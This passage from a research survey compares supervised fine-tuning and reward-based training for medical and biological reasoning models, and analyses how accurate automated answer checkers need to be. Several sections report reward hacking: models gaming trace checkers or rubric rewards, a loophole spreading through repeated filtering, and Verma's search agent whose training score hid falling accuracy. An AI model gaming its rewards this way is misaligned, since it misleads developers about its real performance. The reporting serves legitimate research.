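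The final model, AlphaMed, learned from 19,178 questions, including all of MedQA and a sample of MedMCQA. It scored 76.2% on MedQA, compared with 72.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 75.8% for m1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest test, MedXpertQA, AlphaMed scored 22.1%, HuatuoGPT-o1 16.8% and m1 19.8%.

However, AlphaMed started from a Llama model that Meta had already fine-tuned on general instructions, so it shows that a developer can skip SFT on medical reasoning, not that SFT is unnecessary. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues measured the starting model at 58.7% on MedQA, but *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 70.9%. From that baseline, the gain would be about 3 points instead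 of 15.5.

All these scores are now out of date. The same list has DeepSeek-R1, a general model from January 2025, at 90.3% on MedQA, and exams of this kind no longer distinguish between the best models. The experiments are still useful for comparing training methods.

### Written reasoning against keys on the same questions

*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and GRPO more directly, using 16,512 exam questions that had both an answer key and a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1. The traces were used for SFT and the keys for GRPO, starting each time from a model that reads both images and text. The trained models were tested on six sets of medical questions with images.

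| Model | Untrained | SFT on reasoning traces | GRPO on keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 53.5% | 43.8% | 54.9% |

Training with the answer keys helped a little, while training on the gold answers did considerable harm, which a difference in the effort of producing them can't explain. The traces were not bad in themselves, since traces from the same teacher had brought m1 close to AlphaMed on written exams. Huang and colleagues suggest that long, text-only reasoning may be a poor fit for a model that also has to interpret images. SFT also used a learning rate at least ten times that of GRPO, so it was more likely to damage existing skills. The result is good evidence that reward training does less harm, but it only weakly supports the claim that gold answers are the wrong thing to learn from.

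### Answers that are not a letter

Most medical questions don't come with a list of options. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, tried to check short written answers with the help of the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that assigns a code to each medical concept. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a code, while the drugs heparin and warfarin have different ones. A program lists the different concepts in each text. If the model's answer contains $a$ concepts, the correct answer contains $b$, and they share $s$, the reward is

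$$R = \frac{2s}{a + b}$$

If the correct answer is "nitrofurantoin", a response that names only this drug gets 1 and one that names only ciprofloxacin gets 0. A response that names nitrofurantoin but also mentions pregnancy and bladder infection gets 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. "Do not give nitrofurantoin" also gets 1, because the formula only counts concepts, regardless of what the response says about them. Tanna and Jindal therefore gave concept overlap a weight of only 0.3 in the reward. The score from a language model judge had a weight of 0.6, and a penalty for padding and repetition made up the rest.

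The models were trained on MedQA questions, with the text of the options as answers. The two main measures were exact match with the correct answer and word overlap, which gives partial credit.

| Model | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, rewards | Word overlap, SFT | Word overlap, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 68.0% | 70.0% | 0.145 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 57.0% | 65.0% | 0.124 | 0.168 |
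| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 77.5% | training collapsed | 0.134 | – |

For Phi-3-mini, the gain in exact matches could have been due to chance. Removing the judge from the reward lowered its exact matches to 59.2%, well below SFT. In a test, the program that identifies concepts missed a third of them, and 22% of those it reported were wrong. Reward training failed at every setting tried on the largest model, and plain SFT on that model gave the most exact matches in the study.

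The measurements also have problems. Average word overlap is far lower than the share of exact matches, which would be impossible if "exact match" meant a word-for-word match, because each such answer has an overlap of 1. "Exact match" must therefore count something looser. Shorter answers might also explain part of the gain in overlap. The published formula for the judge's reward depends only on how certain the judge is, so a judge certain that an answer deserves 0 out of 5 gives as much reward as one certain that it deserves 5. Concept overlap is a reasonable idea, but these results don't establish that it works better than SFT.

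### A model for clinical trials

Records of past research can also supply answer keys. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, collected 1.6 million trial records and built eight tasks from them. They used SFT to train two 8-billion-parameter models on all eight tasks, then used GRPO on the two tasks where they judged SFT insufficient.

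One task was to write a search query that finds the studies needed for a review of medical evidence. During training, the model sent its queries to PubMed, a database of medical research. The reward was the share of the studies in the published review that appeared among the first 100 results. Many different queries can find the same studies, so rewarding the result makes more sense than imitating one particular query. The other task was to calculate how many participants a trial needs, and the reward depended on how close the answer came to the number the trial's statisticians had chosen.

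| Task | Stages used | Untrained Qwen3-8B or range of open models | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding studies (share in first 100 results) | SFT, then GRPO | about 17% | about 32% |
| Number of participants (average error) | SFT, then GRPO | 575 to 1,770 | 394 |
| Predicting whether a trial will finish (balanced accuracy) | SFT | 52% to 56% | 73% |

SFT probably accounts for nearly all of the gains on the six tasks that had no reward of their own, including the large improvement in predicting whether a trial will finish. For the other two tasks, the main results compare only the finished models with untrained ones, so they don't show how much GRPO added. The study shows that the usual order of stages works in clinical research, but not that the second stage was necessary.

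The answer keys also record what researchers did, which may not have been the best choice. A model that reproduces the sizes of past trials will reproduce any habit of making trials too small. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a model of historical practice.

### The right option for the wrong reason

The main objection to exam keys is that a model can choose the correct option through bad reasoning. For the pregnant patient, it might decide that she has a kidney infection and that nitrofurantoin will cure it. It would still choose the correct letter and earn the full reward. But nitrofurantoin doesn't reach useful levels in kidney tissue, so the same reasoning could seriously harm a patient who did have a kidney infection.

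Multiple choice makes it common for flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. In the earlier example based on Wen and colleagues' analysis, 20% of reasoning traces were sound, and those led to the right answer 90% of the time. If flawed traces succeed 10% of the time, they produce 31% of all correct answers. With only four options, flawed traces might succeed 30% of the time, and would then produce 57%. Training still favours sound reasoning, but the average advantage of a sound trace falls from 1.46 to 0.97.

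One response is to check the reasoning as well as the answer letter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed Med-TIV, which trains a language model to judge whether a reasoning trace contains an error. The model can search medical textbooks and research abstracts several times before it decides. Its reinforcement learning used one label per trace, correct or incorrect, rather than labels for individual steps.

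The researchers used the checker to choose among finished answers, not as a reward for the model that wrote them. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each MedQA question up to 32 times, the checker discarded traces it classified as wrong, and the researchers took the most common remaining answer. Accuracy rose from 61.0% for a single answer to 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for a simple majority vote. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the checker raised accuracy only from 75.3% with a simple vote to 76.0%. In a separate comparison, searching for evidence improved the checker's result by about 1 point.

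Zhang and colleagues measured success by exam accuracy, which doesn't directly show that the chosen reasoning was sound. The checker was also built on the Llama model listed at 70.9% on MedQA, while the smaller model whose answers it checked scored 61.0%, so it may have helped partly because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

A trace checker can also supply rewards. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's responses first by whether the option is correct and then by a trace checker's score, so a persuasive wrong answer never ranks above a correct one. Average accuracy on four medical tests was 60.0% before training, 62.7% after ordinary GRPO and 65.2% with the combined ranking. When the model was trained with the trace checker's score and a format reward but no answer key, its medical outputs were unusable. In longer training on mathematics with the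 answer key, the trace scores kept rising while accuracy fell slightly, so the key limited but did not prevent the damage from gaming the checker.

When few responses are correct, the ranking gives some wrong ones a positive advantage. If 2 of 8 are correct, the advantages fall in equal steps from +2 to −2, so the two best-rated wrong responses receive +0.86 and +0.29. Training then makes those wrong answers more probable because their reasoning was rated highly. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) is stricter. After an initial SFT stage, it rewards a correct answer only if the retrieved evidence supports the model's explanation.

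### What physicians' marking criteria cost

For open questions, physicians can write marking criteria for a language model to apply. In the case of the pregnant patient, an answer might gain 5 points for asking about drug allergies and lose 8 for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations, includes physician-written criteria of this kind, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses them as the starting point for training rewards.

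For the Japanese adaptation *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians received about 11,000 yen per case (roughly \$70 at 150 yen to the dollar) for a planned hour of work, half for preparing the case and half for two reviews. Applying the criteria is far cheaper. One model made 30,780 judgements for \$28.70, so marking a response, which took 18 judgements, cost about 1.7 cents.

The table combines these figures with the earlier assumption of 100 responses per question at 6 cents each, and with the assumption that a physician would also take an hour to write a gold answer. The cost of machine-written criteria is based on the roughly 5,300 tokens per question that *ProMedical* (2026) reports, at \$15 per million.

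| Cost per question | Gold answer, SFT | Exam key, RLVR | Physician's criteria | Machine-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, key or criteria | \$70 | none (already published) | \$70 | \$0.08 |
| Writing 100 responses | – | \$6 | \$6 | \$6 |
| Marking 100 responses | – | almost nothing | \$1.70 | \$1.70 |
| Total | \$70 | \$6 | \$78 | \$8 |

Checking an answer no longer takes less work than writing one when a physician has to write new criteria for every question. The work may be greater still, because some criteria fail. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) accepted a set of criteria only if it consistently scored the note that the criteria's author had judged best above the one judged worst. About half the sets passed (3,060 of 5,797).

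Machine-written criteria lower the cost again, if they are good enough. Shah and colleagues found them about 1,000 times cheaper than clinicians' criteria. In later experiments, rankings based on them agreed with rankings based on a clinician's criteria about as well as two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.38 to 0.43). But agreement between clinicians was low, and most notes by then scored so highly that there was little difference between them to rank. The study also used the criteria to evaluate clinical notes, not to train a model. Its lead authors work for the company that makes the note-writing tool.

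Developers already use machine-written criteria in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o wrote them for the 20,000 medical prompts. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) trained a separate model to write them, because larger models wrote better criteria but cost too much to run. A model trained on such criteria may learn to satisfy them without giving better advice, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce.

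In *ClinAlign* (2026), criteria that physicians had edited gave better training results than the machine's first drafts. The researchers then drew general principles from the edited criteria and had a model use them to write new ones. These worked nearly as well as the physicians' versions, and the researchers extended the method to 16,872 more questions from real users. Checking answers can therefore still take less work than writing them if physicians' edits on a limited number of cases guide the criteria for many others. This depends on how well the principles fit cases that no physician has reviewed.

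### From exam questions to patients

Exam questions omit much of a clinician's work. The question about the pregnant patient gives her temperature, the result of the kidney examination and a short list of treatments, one of which is correct. In a clinic, the clinician has to decide what to ask and what to examine, and the patient may leave out something important.

A reward for the final choice doesn't teach these steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that the right prescription may depend on first checking kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that skips these checks can still choose the right drug for most patients. Nitrofurantoin, for example, is unsuitable for people whose kidneys work poorly. A model that always prescribed it for bladder infections in mid-pregnancy would do well on questions like the one above, but would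 also give the drug to patients the checks would have ruled out.

Clinical decisions also often have more than one defensible answer, and the right one can depend on what the patient wants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't capture the full range of clinical reasoning and that open questions often need human judges. Wang and colleagues recommend their models only as support for experts and warn that people may trust the output too readily. None of these experiments measured whether patients recovered sooner or suffered fewer errors, so a gain of 8 or 15 points on an exam doesn't show that patients would benefit.

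## Evidence from biology, where experiments supply the answer key

In much of biology, unlike in an exam, nobody knows the right answer until someone has done the experiment. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical question: does silencing the gene ABCF1 in HepG2 cells, a line of liver cancer cells, change the activity of another gene, ARCN1? Researchers get the answer key by silencing ABCF1 in some cells, leaving others alone, and comparing how much RNA (the working copy of a gene) the two groups make from ARCN1.

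A gold answer would have to explain how losing one gene affects another, which nobody knows for many pairs of genes. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that expert-written reasoning fixes in advance which steps count as good, so it contains assumptions about the mechanism as well as the answer. Biology therefore resembles the open problems of mathematics, except that answers are checked by laboratory experiments instead of a proof checker.

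### What a measurement costs

Once the measurements exist, checking a prediction against them takes almost no effort. Wu and colleagues took their answer keys from Tahoe-100M, a public collection of about 100 million single-cell measurements from drug experiments. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) describes the experiments that produce new measurements as time-consuming and expensive. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, so silencing each gene once in a single type of cell takes about 20,000 experiments.

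How much this matters depends on the question. If the model has to predict the result of a particular experiment, one measurement can check every response it writes. The experiment is then part of $k$, the cost of an answer key in the earlier formula, which the developer pays once per question. If the model proposes something of its own, such as a new drug, each response needs its own experiment, and the expense becomes part of $c$, which the developer pays for every response. Wei's hypotheses that take years to test are an extreme case of the second kind.

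The answer key also depends on what counts as a change. Wu and colleagues label a gene "up" if its activity rises at least 1.5-fold and "down" if it falls by at least a third, provided the change is statistically significant. They use "no" only when the measured change is very small and nowhere near significant, and they discard everything in between. A gene whose activity rises by 40% therefore never appears in training or testing. These rules make the key more reliable, but they also make the task easier than predicting the response of an arbitrary gene.

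### More than 100 models on DNA, RNA and proteins

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on three biological tasks, varying one part of the training at a time. They connected small language models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, to existing models that turn biological data into numbers a language model can use.

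In the DNA task, the model reads a normal and a mutated stretch of DNA with a description of the genes involved, and names the resulting disease. In the RNA task, it chooses which of five genes is the best drug target for a disease, and in the protein task, it lists a protein's functions. The answer keys came from curated databases and earlier experiments. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generated the reasoning in the gold answers for the DNA task.

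The out-of-domain questions covered gene networks, a disease and two species that were absent from training. Fesser and colleagues consider this a harder test than most in mathematics, because an unfamiliar disease may work by a different mechanism, while an unfamiliar math problem often has the same underlying structure as the training problems.

The table shows the results for the smaller model on the DNA task.

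| Training | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| SFT, 1 pass | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| SFT, 4 passes | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| SFT, 8 passes | 89.3% | 72.5% |
| SFT, 16 passes | 90.7% | 70.3% |
| SFT, 32 passes | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| SFT, 8 passes, then GRPO, 4 passes | 93.2% | 78.2% |
| SFT, 8 passes, then GRPO, 16 passes | 92.4% | 81.5% |

With more SFT, the model kept improving on familiar networks after it had begun to get worse on unfamiliar ones. In the paper's summary, which differs slightly from its detailed results, in-domain accuracy rises from about 68% to 90%, while out-of-domain accuracy peaks near 73% and then falls to 68%. The pattern was similar for the larger model and the other two tasks.

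This supports the view that imitation has the wrong objective, but the decline came from repeating the same gold answers. When Fesser and colleagues trained the protein models on more and more examples, using each only once, out-of-domain scores rose and then levelled off. A developer who can get new gold answers may therefore avoid much of the decline.

Reinforcement learning starting from the strongest SFT models improved out-of-domain results on all three tasks. Fesser and colleagues report gains during this stage of about 5 percentage points for DNA and 0.08 on the protein score, which runs from 0 to 1. Their detailed results imply larger gains, of about 10 points and 0.27. Sagtani and Garg found almost no such benefit after SFT, but their out-of-domain tasks were much closer to the training tasks.

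Some of the improvement may have little to do with biology. The larger protein model scored 0.34 on unfamiliar species after four passes of SFT and 0.68 after one further pass of GRPO. Such a sudden jump suggests that the model partly learned to list functions in a form that scores well, especially since the reward and the test used the same measure.

An audit of the smaller RNA model supports the same conclusion. Before reinforcement learning, only 79% of its out-of-domain responses contained a final answer that the program could read, and 55% of all responses were correct, so about 69% of the readable answers were right. After reinforcement learning, every audited response was readable, and final accuracy was also 69%. Better formatting could therefore explain this model's whole out-of-domain gain. Its in-domain accuracy fell from 87.5% to 78.5%. The DNA results are more convincing, although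 the paper has no similar audit for them.

Extra pretraining also helped a great deal. Fesser and colleagues trained the smaller DNA model on 200,000 general biology documents before SFT. This raised its out-of-domain accuracy after SFT from 72% to 94%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 96%. Evidently, the model could learn much of what it had lacked on unfamiliar networks from ordinary text, without rewards.

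### Dividing eight passes between the two stages

Fesser and colleagues also fixed the total at eight passes and varied how many went to each stage. They used the smaller Qwen model and a small model from Google's Gemma family. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy.

| SFT passes + GRPO passes | DNA, Qwen | DNA, Gemma | RNA, Qwen | RNA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 8 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 66.2% | 68.3% |
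| 1 + 7 | 74.6% | 76.2% | 77.7% | 72.6% |
| 2 + 6 | 75.2% | 79.6% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| 3 + 5 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 4 + 4 | 75.2% | 77.2% | 66.9% | 71.4% |
| 6 + 2 | 70.1% | 71.3% | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 + 0 | 71.3% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% |

One to three passes of SFT followed by GRPO gave the best result in every column, ahead of either stage alone. On the RNA task, GRPO alone beat SFT alone by about 10 points. The untrained models had scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five genes, but guessing still produces at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight responses. A short list of options therefore gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce even when the model does little better than chance, whereas guesses at a mathematics problem are rarely correct.

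A pass of GRPO, with eight responses to each DNA or RNA question, takes much more computation than a pass of SFT, so Fesser and colleagues don't claim to have found the best split between the two for a given amount of computation. The extra computation matters less when comparing the mixture with SFT alone, since SFT did worse out-of-domain after 16 or 32 passes than after four or eight. The researchers also scored only final answers, so the models may have reached some correct answers by shortcuts.

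### PertMind: rewards from drug experiments

Wu and colleagues built PertMind from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Given a cell line, a drug and a gene, the model predicts whether the drug raises the gene's activity, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The prompt also contains facts from biological databases and the results of related experiments.

The gold answers for SFT came from the untrained model itself. It wrote eight responses to each question, and a program kept those that passed five tests:

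1. The final answer matches the measurement.
2. The response has the required structure and a single clear answer.
3. It doesn't claim to know the hidden measurements.
4. Each biological claim cites evidence in the prompt or carries a label saying that it is an inference.
5. The reasoning runs all the way from the drug's target, through a pathway (a group of genes that work together), to the gene in question.

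Training began with one pass of SFT on these responses, followed by three passes of GRPO on all the training questions. A question with no response that passed the five tests couldn't be used for SFT, but it could still be used for reinforcement learning because the reward requires only the measured result. Even a model guessing among the three labels would get all eight answers wrong in only 4% of groups.

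The reward also covers part of the reasoning. Before its final answer, the model predicts whether up to three relevant pathways become more or less active, and a program compares these predictions with the measured responses of the other genes in each pathway. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{gene}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{pathway}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where each term on the right lies between 0 and 1. A response with the wrong final answer can earn at most 0.20, so it always ranks below one with the right answer. When all eight final answers are wrong, or all are right, the pathway term can still separate the better responses from the worse.

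On five cell lines absent from training, PertMind matched or slightly outperformed a system built on Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. SFT substantially improved on the untrained model, and rewarding the final answer then added a modest gain. Showing the model the pathways without rewarding its predictions about them didn't help further, but the full reward gave the best results. With shuffled pathway labels, the model did worse than after SFT alone, so the benefit depended on real biological information. Wu and colleagues report no run-to-run variation for this comparison, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

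PertMind also did far better than the SFT model at working backwards from a change in cells to the gene that researchers had altered, a task outside PertMind's training. It came close to CellNavi, a model specialised for that task. This is better evidence of a general benefit than the forward predictions, because PertMind could not repeat answers from its training.

Wu and colleagues believe that rewards mostly concentrate probability on strategies the pretrained model already had. They found that the untrained model's samples often included the right label, though neither its most probable answer nor a majority vote was reliably correct. With three labels, however, five random guesses include the right one 87% of the time, so the sampling result is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Pass@k is a better test of that view on problems with many possible answers.

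### A simulated cell as the checker

A developer without measurements can use a computer model of the cell to predict an experiment's result, then use that prediction as the answer key. Istrate and colleagues did this in 2025 with rbio1, a language model that predicts whether silencing one gene affects another and in which direction. Fawkes and colleagues describe the cell models as a soft checker, which gives a degree of support instead of a firm verdict. Such a checker can cover any number of experiments that nobody has done.

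Training against a simulator can also pass the simulator's mistakes on to the language model. Suppose the simulator gives a probability of 0.7 that silencing ABCF1 lowers the activity of ARCN1, and each response is rewarded with the probability of its prediction. A response that predicts a fall receives 0.7, and one that predicts no fall receives 0.3. If real cells show no fall, training still favours the wrong prediction, and more samples strengthen it. A simulator that gives the correct answer the higher probability on 80% of questions would pull a language model towards 80% accuracy, even if the model had started at 85%.

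GRPO can also discard the simulator's uncertainty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the responses earn 0.7 and half earn 0.3, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0 or of 0.51 and 0.49. Wu and colleagues avoid a similar problem with uncertain measurements by multiplying the whole update for a question by a weight between 0.1 and 1 after the division. A developer could do the same with a simulator's confidence, but this helps only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

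The quality of existing simulators is a reason for caution. Fawkes and colleagues point out that, until recently, machine learning methods for predicting the effects of such experiments often did worse than averaging the training results. In their own tests, a simple method beat all but one of the more complex models they compared. It predicts the effect of silencing a gene by finding related genes in a database and averaging the measured effects of silencing them.

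They then used reinforcement learning to improve the lists of related genes. A language model adds or removes genes, and the reward depends on how well the new average predicts a measured result. The edited lists performed about as well as the best existing model, including for genes that were not in training. Here the predictions are checked against real measurements, and gold answers are unavailable for a different reason, which is that nobody knows the best list and there are far too many possible lists to try them all. Scoring a list, however, takes only a simple calculation.

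### Keys from papers and partial credit

Published papers contain many more results than the large experimental collections, but those results are written in prose. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 77,700 papers into 345,000 questions, mostly multiple choice, that a program can check. The answer key is based on what the papers report, so it repeats any errors in them, and the model that writes the questions can add more.

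Hsu and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on 50,000 of these questions, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model. For SFT, they took the gold answers from a larger Llama model. Average accuracy on five tests was 33.7% before training, 36.2% after SFT and 40.4% after GRPO. Excluding a test with only 19 biology questions shrinks GRPO's lead over SFT from 4.2 points to 1.8. Training with GRPO on about 150,000 questions raised the five-test average to 42.8%.

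Some biological answers are phrases, which makes exact matching too strict. In *Gene-R1*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to name the function that a set of genes shares. The same function might be listed as "TNFR signaling" in one database and "regulation of the tumor necrosis factor receptor signaling" in another. If only an exact match earns a reward, nearly every response to such a question fails. Wang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for similar meaning and for words in the same order, which worked better than exact matching.

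The gold answers for SFT came from OpenAI's o1 model, because writing the reasoning by hand was considered impractical, and were filtered by how closely the final answer matched the answer key. On 106 gene sets from other sources, no single training stage consistently improved results, but the full sequence did, and the largest gain came with reinforcement learning. The finished models were comparable to GPT-4 on these sets but did not beat it on every measure.

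Partial credit can also go to an answer that is worded like the correct one but means the opposite. "Activation of TNF signaling" and "inhibition of TNF signaling", for example, share three of their four words. The tests measured wording and meaning much as the reward did, so a higher score may partly reflect closer imitation of a database's phrasing.

### Right predictions from false mechanisms

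As with exam keys, flawed reasoning can earn the full reward here, and Chan and colleagues consider this especially harmful in science. Biologists often want the explanation because it suggests the next experiment. A model that guesses the right result but invents a plausible mechanism could lead them to waste months of laboratory work. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which one model reached 95% accuracy on diagnoses, but 68% of its reasoning was clinically incorrect.

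Questions with few possible answers make this worse. If the only options are "up" and "down", flawed traces reach the correct answer about half the time. In the earlier example where 20% of traces are sound, flawed traces would then produce 69% of all correct answers, up from 57% with four options. The average advantage of a sound trace would fall from 0.97 to 0.65.

PertMind's results on new cell lines don't rule out such shortcuts. The drugs and genes in the test could also occur in training, and the prompt could include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in other cells. A model that copied this result would often be right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards may allow shortcuts and that nothing verifies the written explanation. The pathway reward does check one intermediate claim against real data, but it uses RNA, which may not reflect protein activity.

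Chan and colleagues instead trained a checker to judge each step of the reasoning. Expert labels would have cost too much, so they automatically labeled 351,000 reasoning traces about gene silencing. A language model judged each step under three different prompts. Other models continued the reasoning from that step several times, and the step counted as correct if enough of the continuations reached the measured answer. A majority vote decided the final label. To find the most reliable labels, the researchers then tested whether the judges agreed on a step and on similar steps.

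They used the checker to choose the best of eight responses, not as a reward for training. On a cell line new to the checker, the average F1 score, which balances missed changes against false alarms, was 53.2 out of 100 for a single response, 55.6 for a majority vote and 64.0 for the checker's choice. Training on 100,000 carefully selected traces worked about as well as training on all of them. When the checker chose among responses from rbio1, the score rose from 56.6 for a single response to 70.6.

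These gains don't show that the chosen explanations were true. If a step names the wrong protein but points in the right direction, most continuations will still reach the measured answer, and the step may count as correct. The language model judges were also given the right answer, and Chan and colleagues measured success by final predictions alone. Testing an explanation directly would mean blocking the step it proposes in real cells and seeing whether the effect disappears, which takes a new experiment for each mechanism.

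## How accurate a cheap check has to be

The arguments for rewards all depend on the checker being right, but it can make two kinds of mistakes, as it did on the baker's problem. A false acceptance rewards a response that fails the task, and a false rejection discourages a correct one.

Suppose a question asks for the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag of 3 red and 9 blue balls, and the answer key is 1/4. A program that compares text accepts "1/4" but rejects "0.25" and "3/12". If 4 of 8 responses are correct, but two write 1/4 and two write 0.25, GRPO gives the correct decimals the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. This does little harm if every key is a fraction in lowest terms, because the model soon learns to write its answers that way. If some keys are decimals, the model can't predict which form will pass.

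Suppose the question has four options, so a guess passes 25% of the time. If the model would succeed only 15% of the time by working the problem out, training favours guessing.

### Why hard questions need a better checker

Let $p$ be the share of responses that are correct, $a$ the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The average reward is

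$$a\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (a-f)\,p$$

If the errors are random, the average reward still rises with the share of correct responses, $p$, as long as the check accepts correct responses at a higher rate, $a$, than wrong ones, $f$. The errors weaken the signal and add noise, but they don't change the goal of training. The share of accepted responses that are correct is $ap / (ap + f(1-p))$, which depends heavily on how hard the question is.

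| Responses that are correct | Accepts 95% of correct, 5% of wrong | Accepts 95% of correct, 1% of wrong | Accepts 60% of correct, 1% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 94% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 38% |

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of correct ones is good enough for questions the model solves half the time, but on questions the model solves 5% of the time, half of the rewarded responses are wrong. False rejections do less harm than false acceptances on these harder questions. The checker in the last column rejects 40% of correct responses, yet a smaller fraction of the responses it rewards on hard questions are wrong than with the checker in the first column.

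A checker's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern than when they are random, because training can strengthen the pattern. Suppose 1% of responses use a loophole that always passes, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time and don't improve. A developer who tested this checker before training would find it 99% accurate. But in the repeated filtering that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed, each round multiplies the odds of the loophole by 1/0.3, so its share of responses reaches 55% after four rounds and 93% after six.

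### A training score that hid a decline

Verma describes a similar case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward was the sum of five parts. The main one measured how many words the model's answer shared with the correct one. The model also earned a bonus when the words of its answer appeared in the passages it had found, and lost points for many searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

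By about step 1,000 the training score was holding at 0.50, but average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Verma found the decline only through this separate test.

The two measures can diverge because a response can share words with the key or earn the bonus without being correct. If the key is "Marie Curie", the response "Marie Curie and Pierre Curie" scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 2) = 0.57 for shared words and 0 for exact match. A wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage still earns the bonus.

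At step 1,302 the responses exceeded the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward was at fault. Verma then multiplied the bonus and penalties by a factor that is 0 when the answer shares no words with the key and rises to 0.73 when it matches completely. According to Verma, this stopped the exploitation, although partly matching answers still earn partial credit.

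The separate test can be wrong too. In one of Verma's mathematics tests, a 512-token limit cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer, and a fallback rule took an intermediate number as the answer, which made the trained model look broken. With a longer limit and a strict rule about where the answer must appear, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the original model. Verma recommends asking for the answer in a fixed place, failing any response that leaves it out, and comparing answers by value so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

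### Answers that rules cannot match

Comparing values helps only when the answer is a value. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the problems in a large collection of Chinese school mathematics had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, with the multiple-choice options removed, the share was 45.4%.

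They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions from each collection, using three different checkers. The first was a rule that accepted a response if it contained the reference answer. The second was a 72-billion-parameter language model that compared the response with the reference answer. The third was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's judgments.

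| Training | School mathematics | College exams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| SFT on reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rewards from the rule | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Rewards from the 72-billion model | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Rewards from the 7-billion checker | 63.0% | 28.1% |

When the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college exams fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the small checker. Accuracy with the rule probably fell because the rule rejects every paraphrase and accepts responses that list several candidate answers, and longer training gives the model more time to adapt to both faults.

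The reference answers had no written reasoning, so the SFT row is a weak baseline. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final tests, which may favour models trained on its verdicts or those of the model trained to imitate it, though its grading agreed closely with GPT-4o's. In the version published in 2026, Su and colleagues report that the advantage also held on seven further benchmarks. A model used as a checker still needs the answer key, but it saves the work of putting every answer into a form that a rule can match.

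### How often model checkers are wrong

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such checkers directly in *VerifyBench*. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four subjects, had one model answer them, and asked experts to mark each response against the reference answer. The experts accepted 45%. The table compares xVerify, a family of specialised checkers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, to Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before judging.

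| Subject | xVerify: verdicts that are right | xVerify: correct responses accepted | Qwen3-14B: verdicts that are right | Qwen3-14B: correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79–83% | 54–65% | 85% | 80% |
| Biology | 87–90% | 90–93% | 84% | 93% |
| Physics | 92–94% | 92–95% | 97% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 95–96% | 94–97% | 93% | 96% |

Results were worst in mathematics, the standard example of a field where answers are easy to check. The specialised checkers rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Advanced problems often have a formula as their answer, and a formula can take many equivalent forms, such as sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x. The checkers correctly judged most of the chemistry answers.

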